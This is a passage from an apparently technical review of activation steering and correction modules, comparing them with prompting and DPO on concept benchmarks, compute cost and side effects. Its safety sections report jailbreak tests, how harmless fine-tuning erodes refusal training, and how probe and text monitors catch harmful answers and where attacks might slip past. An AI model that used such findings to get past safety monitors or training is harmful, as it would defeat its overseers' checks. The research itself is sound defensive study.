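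The module did less well on IFEval's formatting instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting achieved 85.7% compliance and the best version of the module achieved 71.9%. Five of the 12 instruction types contain a detail such as the required number of sections, and a module trained for one general behaviour cannot receive that detail. Adding a single-layer version of the module to prompting raised compliance from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B and from 66.8% to 83.2% on Gemma-2-2B, although the smaller model's text became somewhat less coherent.

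### Flow-based steering

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced the single push of a steering vector with several smaller moves. Their method, FLAS, trains a network to compute a velocity v, which gives the direction and speed at which a hidden state should move. The velocity depends on the current state h, the time t since the movement began and a written description c of the concept. At layer 20, FLAS works as follows:

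1. The host's first few layers, kept frozen, turn the description into activations.
2. The trained network reads these activations and the hidden states, and computes a velocity for each token.
3. The system moves each state a short way along its velocity, then computes a new velocity at the new position.
4. After N moves, the host continues from the result.

Each move follows Euler's method, a standard way to approximate a continuous path:

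h_next = h + (T/N)·v(h, t, c)

The flow time T sets the strength of the correction, which is applied in N moves. Jin and colleagues used N = 3 and T = 2. As with RE-Control, the correction would amount to a steering vector if the moves were always identical, but it adapts to the state because they vary. For example, suppose the state is a single number h, with v = 3 − h, T = 1.5 and N = 3, so that each move covers half the remaining distance to 3. A state that starts at 0 moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625. A state that starts at 2 is already closer to 3, so it moves only 0.875 in total, to 2.875.

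RE-Control follows an estimated reward, whereas FLAS learns its velocities from example responses that express each concept. Training varied T between 0.5 and 2 so that the network would work at different strengths. It also penalized the network for giving different concepts similar velocities. FLAS takes the concept as text, so it can also attempt concepts that were not in its training data.

On such new concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 with Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. Recomputing the velocity helped on Gemma-2-2B, where a one-step version scored 0.837, but ten steps, at 1.020, were no better than three. The network for Gemma-2-2B had 97.6 million parameters and trained on about 16,000 concepts. It overtook prompting only when trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. FLAS also slows the generation of every token.

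FLAS's lead of 0.022 on Gemma-2-9B is too small to establish that it is better, given that the standard error of its score on Gemma-2-2B was 0.024. Jin and colleagues also took the prompting scores from earlier papers, and they had to test FLAS on a different selection of held-out concepts because the original list isn't public.

Another weakness of AxBench is that none of its three criteria covers factual accuracy. In one example from the FLAS paper, the concept was "numerical references or identifiers" and the question was why stars are hard to see in cities. FLAS gave an answer citing "181,000 artificial lights" and "$1,200 in damages". These figures look invented, but the answer scored 1.2, while the sensible answer produced by prompting scored 0 because it lacked numbers.

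### The comparison after counting side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma hosts and added eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals. Every activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer module raised the concept score on Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

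The next table shows part of the results for Gemma-2-2B. The first two columns show changes for English, on a scale of 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 92% |
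| All-layer prompt imitation | 1.31 | 0.48 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 43% |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 46% |

In this test, LoRA matched FLAS at expressing concepts and lost less than half as much relevance, whereas FLAS had ranked above LoRA on AxBench. But Yang and colleagues trained on 500 concepts, and FLAS had needed several thousand to beat prompting on new ones. Their test compares FLAS with its rivals on the same amount of data and doesn't measure how well FLAS can do with more.

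### Steering against DPO

AxBench provides little evidence about safety, because working a topic into an answer differs from refusing a harmful request. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between safety training and steering. Its three hosts were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Every method in the main experiment received the same 5,406 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe response.

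For DPO, the researchers trained a LoRA on these pairs and merged it into the weights. The steering methods used the same pairs as contrasts between activations:

- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) subtracts the average activation for unsafe responses from the average for safe ones.
- Probe steering trains a linear probe to separate the two groups and adds the probe's direction, as in ITI.
- Flow-based steering learns velocities that carry unsafe activations towards safe ones. This version uses no written concept, so it isn't quite the method that Jin and colleagues tested.

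Guan and colleagues used two jailbreak tests, AIM and refusal suppression. An answer counted as unsafe if a judge model classified it as giving usable help with the harmful request. Its labels matched a human reviewer's on 98.6% of 624 answers. The table shows average results across the three host models, before and after a later round of harmless fine-tuning on 20,000 general instructions.

| Method | AIM, unsafe: before | After | Refusal suppression, unsafe: before | After | Over-refusal: before | After | MMLU: before |
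|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | 41.1% | 73.5% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 65.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 1.7% | 14.9% | 27.7% | 17.5% | 65.3% |
| CAA | 40.7% | 73.9% | 29.1% | 39.8% | 21.7% | 16.4% | 66.3% |
| Probe steering | 40.9% | 73.5% | 28.9% | 39.1% | 20.3% | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| Flow-based | 30.8% | 60.2% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 28.1% | 30.8% | 61.6% |

Before the later fine-tuning, DPO nearly eliminated unsafe answers. Flow-based steering prevented about a quarter to a third of them, with the same over-refusal as DPO and a lower MMLU score. These side effects occurred mostly in the smallest host model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where DPO raised over-refusal from 47.6% to 69.2% and flow-based steering cut the MMLU score from 57.6% to 43.2%. DPO slightly lowered over-refusal on Llama, and flow-based steering left the MMLU scores of the two larger hosts about the same or slightly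 higher.

CAA and probe steering had almost no effect. One likely reason is that Guan and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 and applied it at strength 1, which is probably tiny compared with the hidden states. In the AlphaSteer tests, a constant refusal vector blocked every jailbreak on the same Llama model but made the model far less useful. More strength alone wouldn't have fixed CAA, though. At strength 4 in one layer of Llama, it raised the unsafe rate from 38.8% to 61.8%. Its vectors came from the last token of finished responses, which may be a poor place to find what determines whether the host model refuses.

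### How much data, and how good

Guan and colleagues also tested different training data on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without correction, the model's unsafe rate on refusal suppression was 34.9%. The table shows the rate after training on pairs of one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe response.

| Pairs | DPO | Flow-based steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
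| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Flow-based steering was better with a few hundred pairs and then stopped improving. The unsafe rates for CAA and probe steering stayed near 35% throughout. Data quality also mattered for DPO. Its unsafe rate was 9.9% with the full, unfiltered dataset of 63,094 pairs, far worse than with the 5,406 filtered pairs. With unfiltered data, the unsafe rate for flow-based steering never fell below 30.1%.

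Flow-based steering's advantage over DPO with little data may come from the training schedule. DPO training made two passes through the data with 256 pairs per weight update, so with 200 pairs it made only about two updates. Flow-based steering made ten passes in much smaller batches, probably giving it hundreds of updates. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets also brought more training steps. Training DPO for longer on the same 200 pairs would show whether it needs more data.

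The results also depended on subject matter. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, neither DPO nor flow-based steering learned to prevent unsafe answers about cybercrime after training on 787 pairs on that subject. The unsafe rate was 37.3% without correction, 38.3% with DPO and 42.8% with flow-based steering.

### What later fine-tuning undoes

Harmless fine-tuning raised DPO's unsafe rate on AIM from 2.7% to 43.6%, slightly above the original host's 41.1%. But the same fine-tuning raised the unprotected host's rate to 73.5%, so DPO still offered more protection than any steering method. The 43.6% is an average across hosts with very different results. DPO's rate was 2.9% on Llama and 86.9% on Qwen2.5-14B.

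Fine-tuning can also make a module outside the weights less effective, because it changes the host around the module. Guan and colleagues attached the old flow-based module to the fine-tuned hosts, and its average unsafe rate doubled to 60.2%. On Llama the result depended on the layer. The unsafe rate fell from 15.3% to 9.9% with the module at layer 16, but rose from 7.7% to 71.2% with one at layer 8. Layer 8 had the better rate on the original host, so an operator can't choose the more durable layer by testing only that host.

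Rebuilding the module after each update could help. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a related method that injects a steering vector into the safety-related directions of the fine-tuned model. Guan and colleagues kept their original vectors to test whether the protection would last.

### Probes against text monitors

Internal methods came much closer to matching the alternatives when they only had to detect unsafe answers. Guan and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on activations from layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B and compared them with two text monitors, language models that read the conversation and judge its safety. One monitor was a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on the same data source as the probes. The other was Qwen3Guard, a specialized 4-billion-parameter model used as released.

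On finished answers, Qwen3Guard reached an AUROC of 0.996 and the best probe 0.982. The gap was wider in practice because a probe also needs a suitable alarm threshold. At thresholds meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, that probe flagged 19.0% of safe answers and Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6%. The researchers set the thresholds using only 51 safe answers, so some error was likely.

The best probe for monitoring an answer as it appeared averaged its scores over a rolling window of 16 tokens and used the highest average. It caught 91.3% of harmful answers and raised an alarm on 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard, a text monitor, caught 94.8% of harmful answers, usually earlier, but raised an alarm on 5.8% of safe ones. Another text monitor, the fine-tuned one, caught only 57.5% of harmful answers. The comparison records how far into the answer each alarm came, but not whether any harmful content had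 already appeared.

A probe that reuses the host's activations also adds far less computation than a text filter. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. This saving disappears if the probe was built for a different model from the one that wrote the answer, because the probe's own model must then process the text. Accuracy also falls. On answers from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, the rolling probe's AUROC fell to 0.887, compared with 0.955 for the fine-tuned text monitor.

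### Blocking and regeneration

Guan and colleagues then combined the rolling probe with the models they had trained for safety. When the probe flagged a finished answer, one version of the system replaced it with a fixed refusal, and another asked the model to write a safe replacement. Both versions use an internal detector, but they correct the finished text and leave the host's activations unchanged.

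Blocking or regenerating answers after an alarm worked best where DPO had failed. After harmless fine-tuning, the DPO version of Qwen2.5-14B gave unsafe answers to an average of 50.0% of requests across the two jailbreak tests. Blocking and regeneration each cut this to 4.2%. On 250 safe prompts, blocking caused four additional refusals and regeneration caused three. Blocking also reduced the unsafe rate of the flow-steered version from 63.9% to 5.6%. Responding to an alarm with stronger flow-based steering was less reliable and sometimes produced more unsafe answers.

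On a DPO version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking worked at least as well with Qwen3Guard as with the rolling probe. Both reduced the unsafe rate on AIM from 18.5% to 2.2%. On refusal suppression, the rate was 1.6% with Qwen3Guard and 3.5% with the probe. The probe did not require less computation here either, since the researchers had to run every answer through the 32-billion-parameter model to obtain its activations. They had also set the alarm thresholds on responses to the same two attacks, so other attacks could get past the probe more often.

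### Where internal methods win, and what nobody has compared

Internal methods have compared best with prompting on broad traits and styles. Heyman and Vandeputte steered models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts, at strengths that kept the text as coherent as prompting did. On Qwen2.5-7B, their all-layer module scored 83.9 out of 100 for the traits, while prompting scored 71.6. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were almost equal, at 96.4 and 95.7. Prompting works better than internal methods when an instruction contains specific details, and DPO works better when the developer has thousands of good training pairs.

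Prompting may do relatively better on larger host models. On AxBench, the all-layer module's lead over prompting shrank from 0.140 on Gemma-2-2B to 0.045 on Gemma-2-9B, and FLAS's lead shrank from 0.253 to 0.022. Two sizes can't establish a trend, and the comparison between steering and DPO only covered models of up to 14 billion parameters. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters are likely to follow instructions far better, and none of these experiments tested whether steering still beats prompting on them.

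The safety comparison also left out the simplest alternative, a system prompt that tells the host to refuse harmful requests. AxBench included prompting but measured neither safety nor factual accuracy. The comparisons don't cover correcting factual errors absent from the training data, long conversations or agents that use tools. Guan and colleagues used fixed jailbreaks, so their results don't show how well DPO, steering or the probe would resist an attacker who adapts to the safeguard.

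## Measurements of memory, speed and set-up cost

A correction module adds work or delay at up to four stages. The first is training, which produces the module's weights. The second is preparing the module for a new goal, such as another topic or style, which can require new examples or more training. The third is prefill, when the host model reads the prompt and the module can delay the first token of the answer. The fourth is generation, when the module can delay every later token. The module's weights also take up memory the whole time it is in use.

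Researchers often call a method efficient because it does well on only one of these measures, or for some other reason. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes at most 100 numbers in the host's activations, whereas an ordinary steering vector for Llama-2-7B changes 4,096. Changing fewer numbers may limit side effects, but it saves almost no arithmetic, because even 4,096 additions are negligible beside the billions of operations the host performs for each token. If the 100 numbers lie in several layers, the system also has to interrupt the host several times instead of once.

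### What a parameter count covers

A rank-64 module for a host of width 4,096, such as Llama-2-7B, has 524,288 weights, split equally between W_down (64 × 4,096) and W_up (4,096 × 64). One layer of the host has about 202 million weights, 4 × 4,096² in the attention block and 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 in the MLP. The module is therefore about 0.26% of the size of one layer and 0.008% of the size of the whole model. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up about 1 megabyte, compared with 13.5 gigabytes for the host. A separate module in each of the 32 layers would add 0.25% to the size of the model.

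Each of these weights takes part in about one multiplication per token, so the module's share of the arithmetic is just as small. This holds only if the module needs nothing beyond the activations that the host already computes. *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a module for models that process images and text, with 0.14% as many parameters as its host. At each layer, the module reads the current activation, the activations for two prompts that describe the desired behaviour and its opposite, and the activation that the host would have without steering. The system can compute the activations for the two prompts once and store them, but it needs a new set of unsteered activations for each token of the answer. A straightforward implementation therefore runs the whole host twice per token.

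Some modules are not small by any measure. The Injectable Realignment Model had nearly a third as many parameters as its host.

### Delay before and during the answer

Jin and colleagues timed their flow-based method, FLAS, against three alternatives on one Nvidia A100 data-centre chip, with one request at a time. One alternative, HyperSteer, uses a second network, almost a copy of the host, to turn a written description of a concept into a steering vector, which the system then adds to the host's activations. Each pair of numbers in the table refers to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

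| Method | Parameters trained for all concepts | Work for a new concept | Prefill (ms) | Each later token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | None | None | 35.0 / 57.0 | 34.1 / 57.2 |
| Average difference | None | Collect contrasting examples | 35.9 / 59.8 | 34.5 / 57.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The autoencoder | Choose a feature | 36.5 / 59.6 | 34.0 / 57.5 |
| HyperSteer | 2.62 billion / 9.17 billion | One run of the large network | 124.1 / 182.3 | 34.8 / 57.9 |
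| FLAS | 97.6 million / 255 million | One run of two host layers | 55.1 / 93.6 | 51.8 / 79.5 |

The two kinds of fixed vector caused almost no delay. HyperSteer made prefill about 3.5 times slower on the smaller host and 3.2 times slower on the larger one, but then needed only one addition per token. FLAS has to compute a new change for every token, which made generation 52% slower on the smaller host and 39% slower on the larger one.

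Jin and colleagues advertise that FLAS has less than 1/26 as many parameters as HyperSteer. It therefore needs much less memory, about 0.2 gigabytes compared with HyperSteer's 5 for the smaller host at 16 bits per weight. FLAS starts 69 milliseconds sooner but takes about 17 milliseconds longer per token, so it is slower than HyperSteer for answers longer than four or five tokens. A 128-token answer takes about 4.4 seconds with the host alone, 4.5 with HyperSteer and 6.6 with FLAS.

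The slowdown from FLAS is also larger than its amount of computation would predict. Its network runs three times per token, but three times 97.6 million parameters is only about 11% of the size of the smaller host. Jin and colleagues write that they have not optimized the code. They expect the slowdown to fall to 25–30% on the smaller host and 18–22% on the larger one, partly because stored attention results could be reused across the three runs, but they have not measured this.

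The host model ran much slower than the chip allows. An A100 can read the roughly 5 gigabytes of Gemma-2-2B's weights in about 3 milliseconds, but each token took 34 milliseconds. Most of that time probably went on software overhead, such as starting thousands of small operations one after another. With more efficient software, both the host and the module would run faster, and the percentages could change substantially.

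Preparing a new concept can take more work than these timings suggest. Training ReFT-r1, the single trained direction from AxBench, takes about 666 trillion operations per concept, or about two seconds at an A100's peak speed. The AxBench search over 14 strengths may take longer, and FLAS avoids it by using the same strength for every concept. The AxBench prompts also required a call to GPT-4o-mini for each concept.

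### Otter

The largest savings come from a method that replaces whole extra models. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens*, built Otter for corrections that depend on a second model's judgement. In one such correction, a reward model scores each candidate token together with the text so far, and the system chooses tokens by

score = host's score + 1.5·reward

Running a separate reward model roughly doubles the computation. Otter instead widens the host model, adding extra numbers h′ to each hidden state h and extra rows and columns to each weight matrix. The new columns contain zeros in the original rows, so h′ doesn't affect the host's own numbers, while the new rows use both h and h′. After the last layer, a small output layer turns h′ into the reward.

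Suppose h = (2, −1) and the host's matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 3). Multiplying h by the matrix gives (1, −3). Otter appends 4 to the state and extends the matrix to the rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), so the result is (1, −3, 5). The host's two numbers are unchanged, and the third combines information from the host with Otter's own.

The attention block gets extra heads in the same way. Only normalization needs a code change. It divides every number in a list by a measure of their typical size, so adding numbers to the list would change the host's normalized values. Otter avoids this by computing the measure from the original numbers alone, which requires changing one line.

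Yuan and colleagues report that Otter saves up to 86.5% in space and 98.5% in time compared with DExperts, which runs two extra models as large as the host. Both figures come from a detoxification test on GPT-2-large and cover only the memory and time added to the host's own. The table gives totals as multiples of the host's own memory and time. Its LLaMA-7B figures are for the version that always picks the highest-scoring token.

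| Host | Version | Parameters | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | Host alone | 774 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | DExperts | 2.32 billion | 3.05 | 2.97 |
| | Otter | 1.24 billion | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| LLaMA-7B | Host alone | 6.74 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Separate reward model | 13.49 billion | 2.02 | 2.07 |
| | Otter | 8.51 billion | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| | New output layer only | 6.75 billion | 1.03 | 1.02 |

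DExperts adds 1.97 times the host model's running time and Otter adds 0.03 times, so Otter saves 98.5% of the additional time. The same calculation for additional memory gives a saving of 86.8%, slightly more than the reported 86.5%. Otter's total time is 65% lower than that of DExperts, and its total memory is 58% lower. On LLaMA-7B, where the alternative uses one extra model instead of two, Otter saves 74.5% of the additional memory and 97.2% of the additional time.

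Otter adds 1.77 billion parameters to LLaMA-7B, more than 3,000 times as many as the rank-64 module adds. A developer who would otherwise run the host model alone needs about a quarter more memory. Training the added parameters took 108 minutes on four A100s, compared with 163 minutes for the separate reward model.

The last row of the table shows how much the added parameters raise the average reward. Training only a new output layer on the frozen host added almost no run-time overhead, but it raised the reward only from 3.98 to 4.22. Otter reached 4.92 and the separate reward model 5.03. The measure favours the separate model, because that model also assigned the rewards.

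The 3% increase in time is suspiciously low for a network with 26% more weights. If reading weights from memory had limited the speed, the time should have risen by roughly 26%. As with Gemma, software overhead probably took up much of the host's time and masked the time added by the extra weights. The GPT-2 figures are even odder, because 60% more parameters increased memory use by only 27%, while memory use for DExperts grew in proportion to its parameters.

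Yuan and colleagues also used the widened network to speed up a host model, Vicuna-7B. They trained Otter to guess several tokens ahead, and Vicuna-7B then checked the guesses all at once. Each run took 7% longer but produced 2.91 tokens on average, so generation was 2.72 times as fast. Adding parameters can therefore reduce the time per token, although this version of Otter does not correct the host's output.

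### When the software costs more than the mathematics

Researchers usually attach a module with a hook, a function that the PyTorch software library calls whenever the host model reaches a chosen layer. Miao, Kim and colleagues timed this on a model that controls a robot arm in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026). One call took 127.1 milliseconds with the unmodified model, 158.6 with a steering vector added, 157.4 with a vector from a sparse autoencoder added, and 158.0 with COAST, which multiplies the hidden state by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix.

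The matrix requires about a thousand times as many operations as the vectors, yet all three methods added a delay of about 24%. This rules out the mathematics as the main cause. Miao and colleagues conclude that the delay comes from registering and calling the hook, but the hook alone may not explain it. The model refines each movement in ten steps, so the delay was about 3 milliseconds per step, whereas a simple function call normally takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond. The hook may have stopped the system from using a faster, precompiled version of the model. Timing a hook that returns its input unchanged, with and without precompilation, would test this.

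Elsewhere in the paper, Miao and colleagues put COAST's total overhead below 1%. They base that estimate on the matrix multiplication, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per step on an A100. The 24% figure is closer to what a user of their code would experience.

Computing the matrix takes only seconds, but it requires data from 15 trial runs of the robot on each task, including both successes and failures. Set-up also involves choosing a layer, two strength settings and one of up to four variants of the method. This gives up to 240 combinations per task, and testing each one requires further trials. Miao and colleagues found a way to pick promising settings from the matrices themselves. With it, they tested only 3–8% of the combinations and kept 92–93% of the best one's success rate.

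A hook can add little delay. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model to decline questions that an image can't answer. Ten questions took 839 milliseconds without steering and 847 with it, an increase of 1%. Times varied by about 12 milliseconds between repeated rounds, so the true overhead could be zero or twice the measured 8 milliseconds.

This module edits hidden states only during prefill, not during generation. Its percentage overhead should therefore shrink further when answers are long, but it can't respond to an answer that goes wrong partway through. The timing also excludes the 2.9 seconds needed to set up the hooks at the start of a session, which is as long as the total delay the module adds over about 3,600 questions. Memory rose from 14.8 to 15.3 gibibytes because the system kept a whole sparse autoencoder loaded. The correction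 uses only six of the autoencoder's 32,768 output directions, so much of the extra memory seems avoidable.

### The logit module and its missing cache

Kishore's logit module is slow, at about a second per token, mainly because its implementation ran without a cache. Normally, each attention block stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it processes, and reuses them when processing later tokens. Without this cache, the host must process the whole text again for every new token. For a 200-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the host processes 299 tokens with a cache and 24,950 without one. The difference in time is smaller, because a chip can process many tokens in parallel.

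The module's formula doesn't require this repetition, because no layer of the host takes the logits as input. The keys and values are therefore the same as they would be without the module, and the host can store them as usual. The module adds about 34 million multiplications per token, compared with 403 million for the host's unembedding alone.

A module between layers can use a cache too, but the stored numbers then depend on whether the module was on. If an operator switches off a module at layer 7 mid-conversation, the cached keys and values from the layers above it still reflect the earlier corrections. The operator can accept a cache that mixes corrected and uncorrected values, or have the host process the conversation again. Detectors that switch a correction on for a few tokens at a time, as in SafeRI, create such a mixture by design. A module at the logits avoids this problem.

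In long conversations, the cache can take up far more memory than the module's weights. Llama-2-7B's cache stores about half a megabyte per token at 16 bits, so a rank-64 module takes up as much memory as the cache for two tokens. A 100-token instruction in the prompt adds about 50 megabytes per conversation, unless several conversations share its cache. The second cache in Zhu and colleagues' logit mixture would add about 2 gigabytes for a 4,096-token conversation on a host of this size.

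### Different corrections in one batch

Serving programs such as vLLM process tokens from many conversations together, so the chip reads each of the host's weights once for the whole batch. A single module that applies to every user fits easily into this arrangement. If each user needs a different correction, the amount of extra data depends on the module's form. The table gives the amounts for one layer of Llama-2-7B at 16 bits per number, except for the last row, which covers the whole model.

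| Form of correction | One request | 64 requests, all different |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 8 kilobytes | 0.5 megabytes |
| Rank-64 module | 1 megabyte | 67 megabytes |
| Full matrix, as in COAST | 34 megabytes | 2.1 gigabytes |
| LoRA merged into its own copy of the host | 13.5 gigabytes | 863 gigabytes |

Merging a LoRA into the host model's weights removes the extra computation per token, but this only suits an operator who wants the same correction for everyone. If the LoRAs are kept separate, requests that need different corrections can share one host model, with some extra computation.

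A closed gate may save little time when requests are processed in a batch. If the detector fires for three of 64 requests, the simplest program computes the correction for all 64 and multiplies 61 of the results by zero. To compute only the three, the program must separate them from the rest at every step, which also takes time and can interfere with precompiled code.

Yuan and colleagues write that Otter works with PagedAttention, the method vLLM uses to manage its cache, because Otter only makes the host's matrices larger. However, they measured its speed with Hugging Face's Transformers library on one A100, so an operator can't use the 3% figure to predict the slowdown in vLLM. On a busy server with little software overhead, Otter's slowdown should rise towards 26%, its share of extra weights. Scoring several candidate tokens for each request could slow it further, because a full chip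 can't process them in parallel as a lightly loaded one can. FLAS's slowdown could instead fall from 52% towards the 11% that its arithmetic implies. Running both at batch sizes of 1, 16 and 64 in the same serving program would test these predictions.

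## Audits of unintended changes in behaviour

A module that takes little compute to run can still change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Most developers check for this with a fluency score and a few standard tests, such as MMLU. A model could pass those checks and still have become vaguer, less formal or easier to talk into a harmful answer. In 2026 several teams looked for such changes directly, but they mostly studied steering vectors, so their results may not carry over to trained modules that act on the logits or to text correctors.

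### A matrix of side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, carried out the broadest audit. They listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, humour, caution with numbers and refusal of risky requests, and measured how steering each one changed all the others. Their hosts were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they made a steering vector from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then filled in a matrix in four steps:

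1. They found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the host's text stayed coherent.
2. At five evenly spaced strengths within that range, the host answered 96 prompts four times each. The prompts came in six sets of 16, which covered ambiguous requests, code, documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.
3. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
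4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The average of the 96 slopes is the matrix entry for the effect of one behaviour's vector on another behaviour.

With 67 vectors, 96 prompts and 20 answers per prompt, this takes about 128,000 generations per host.

Suppose the empathy vector is applied at strengths −1, 0 and 1, and the judge's humour scores on one prompt are 2.6, 2.4 and 2.0. The slope is (2.0 − 2.6)/2 = −0.3. If a second prompt has a slope of −0.1, the average slope is −0.2, so raising the strength from −1 to 1 lowers the humour score by 0.4 points on average.

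Some vectors failed to change their target behaviour, and the team left those out of the counts below. A side effect counts if it passed a significance test corrected for the thousands of comparisons.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of possible side effects that occurred | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
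| Median size, in judge points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The median is measured across the whole range, from the strongest push against a behaviour to the strongest push towards it. An operator who starts at zero and pushes one way uses half of that range, so the typical side effect would be 0.10 to 0.13 points. Among the largest effects, the vector for clear policy explanations raised initiative by 1.09 points over its full range on Gemma-3-4B. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

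A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each host's matrix. Vectors at one end of this pattern make answers more elaborate, with more examples, explanation and unrequested suggestions, while vectors at the other end make them terse. Some of these side effects are to be expected. For example, the vector for minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90 points, but the judge's instructions define initiative as offering things the user did not ask for, so a minimal answer will almost always score low.

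Ong and colleagues checked whether such overlaps explained the whole result. Pairs of behaviours that exclude each other in ordinary text were no more common among the side effects than among all pairs. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 9–10% of the variation in scores, and differences in length explained at most 19% of the matrix. About half of the side effects were explained more by other patterns than by elaboration. The matrix therefore reflects a real effect of steering on the host model, but the 22 to 33 side effects per vector are not all independent.

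The scores are less well supported. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but the human check was limited. One team member corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 20 answers on each of 15 behaviours. The judge's ranking met the team's standard for agreement on only four of the 15 behaviours.

### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

For many pairs of behaviours in the matrix, the cosine similarity between their vectors cannot correctly predict how steering towards each behaviour affects the other, because the similarity is the same in both directions but the effects have opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had opposite signs in this way (39, 95 and 53 pairs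 on the three hosts). Most held up in a stricter test of each pair, including all 39 on Gemma-3-4B.

Any similarity measure gives the same value whichever vector comes first:

similarity(A, B) = similarity(B, A)

The measure therefore has to predict the same sign for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. When the true signs differ, one of the predictions must be wrong.

Asymmetry only partly explains why cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly. If 26% of pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure must get one of the two effects wrong in each of those pairs, or 13% of all effects, but it could get the other 87% right. In practice, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects it had not been fitted to, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

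### Forecasting the direction

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that can give different answers for the two orders. It uses between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per host, and it never sees a steered one:

1. For each behaviour, they train a probe r that estimates the judge's score from activations four or five layers above the injection point.
2. They fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at that higher layer from those at the injection point.
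3. They pass the steering vector through W and measure how far the result extends along the other behaviour's probe.

The forecast for A's effect on B is

(W·v_A)·r_B

where v_A is the vector that produces A and r_B is the probe that recognizes B. Swapping the behaviours gives (W·v_B)·r_A, which involves a different vector and a different probe. In a two-number example where W changes nothing, let v_A = (1, 0), r_A = (1, −0.5), v_B = (0, 1) and r_B = (0.5, 1). The forecast for A's effect on B is 0.5, and for B's effect on A it is −0.5. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0, so it predicts no effect either way.

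The method was tested on vectors whose side effects it had not been tuned on. It flagged the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, and got their direction right in 68% of cases on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50–58% of cases. Plain cosine similarity got 66%, 75% and 67% on the effects it flagged, and the differences between it and the method are too small to distinguish from chance. The paper reports the cosine similarity results in an appendix. Its abstract claims a large advantage over simple baselines, which fits the comparison with guessing but not the one with cosine similarity.

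The forecast ranked side effects better than plain cosine similarity on all three hosts, and it covers behaviours that have a probe but no working vector. Its flagged list contained only about a fifth of the largest effects, although it got the direction of those right at least 90% of the time. Knowing which behaviours tend to move under any steering was a better guide to effect size. An operator could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests if it flagged nothing.

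### Changes in the way text is written

Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, studied how steering changes the way answers are written. They used contrastive activation addition, the average-difference method, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The steering vectors came from 11 sets of two-option questions on subjects such as wealth-seeking and the use of force. A judge model compared 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and listed 1,028 differences. The researchers merged these into 26 features and kept the 15 on which the judge's agreement with a human reader was acceptable, though usually only moderate.

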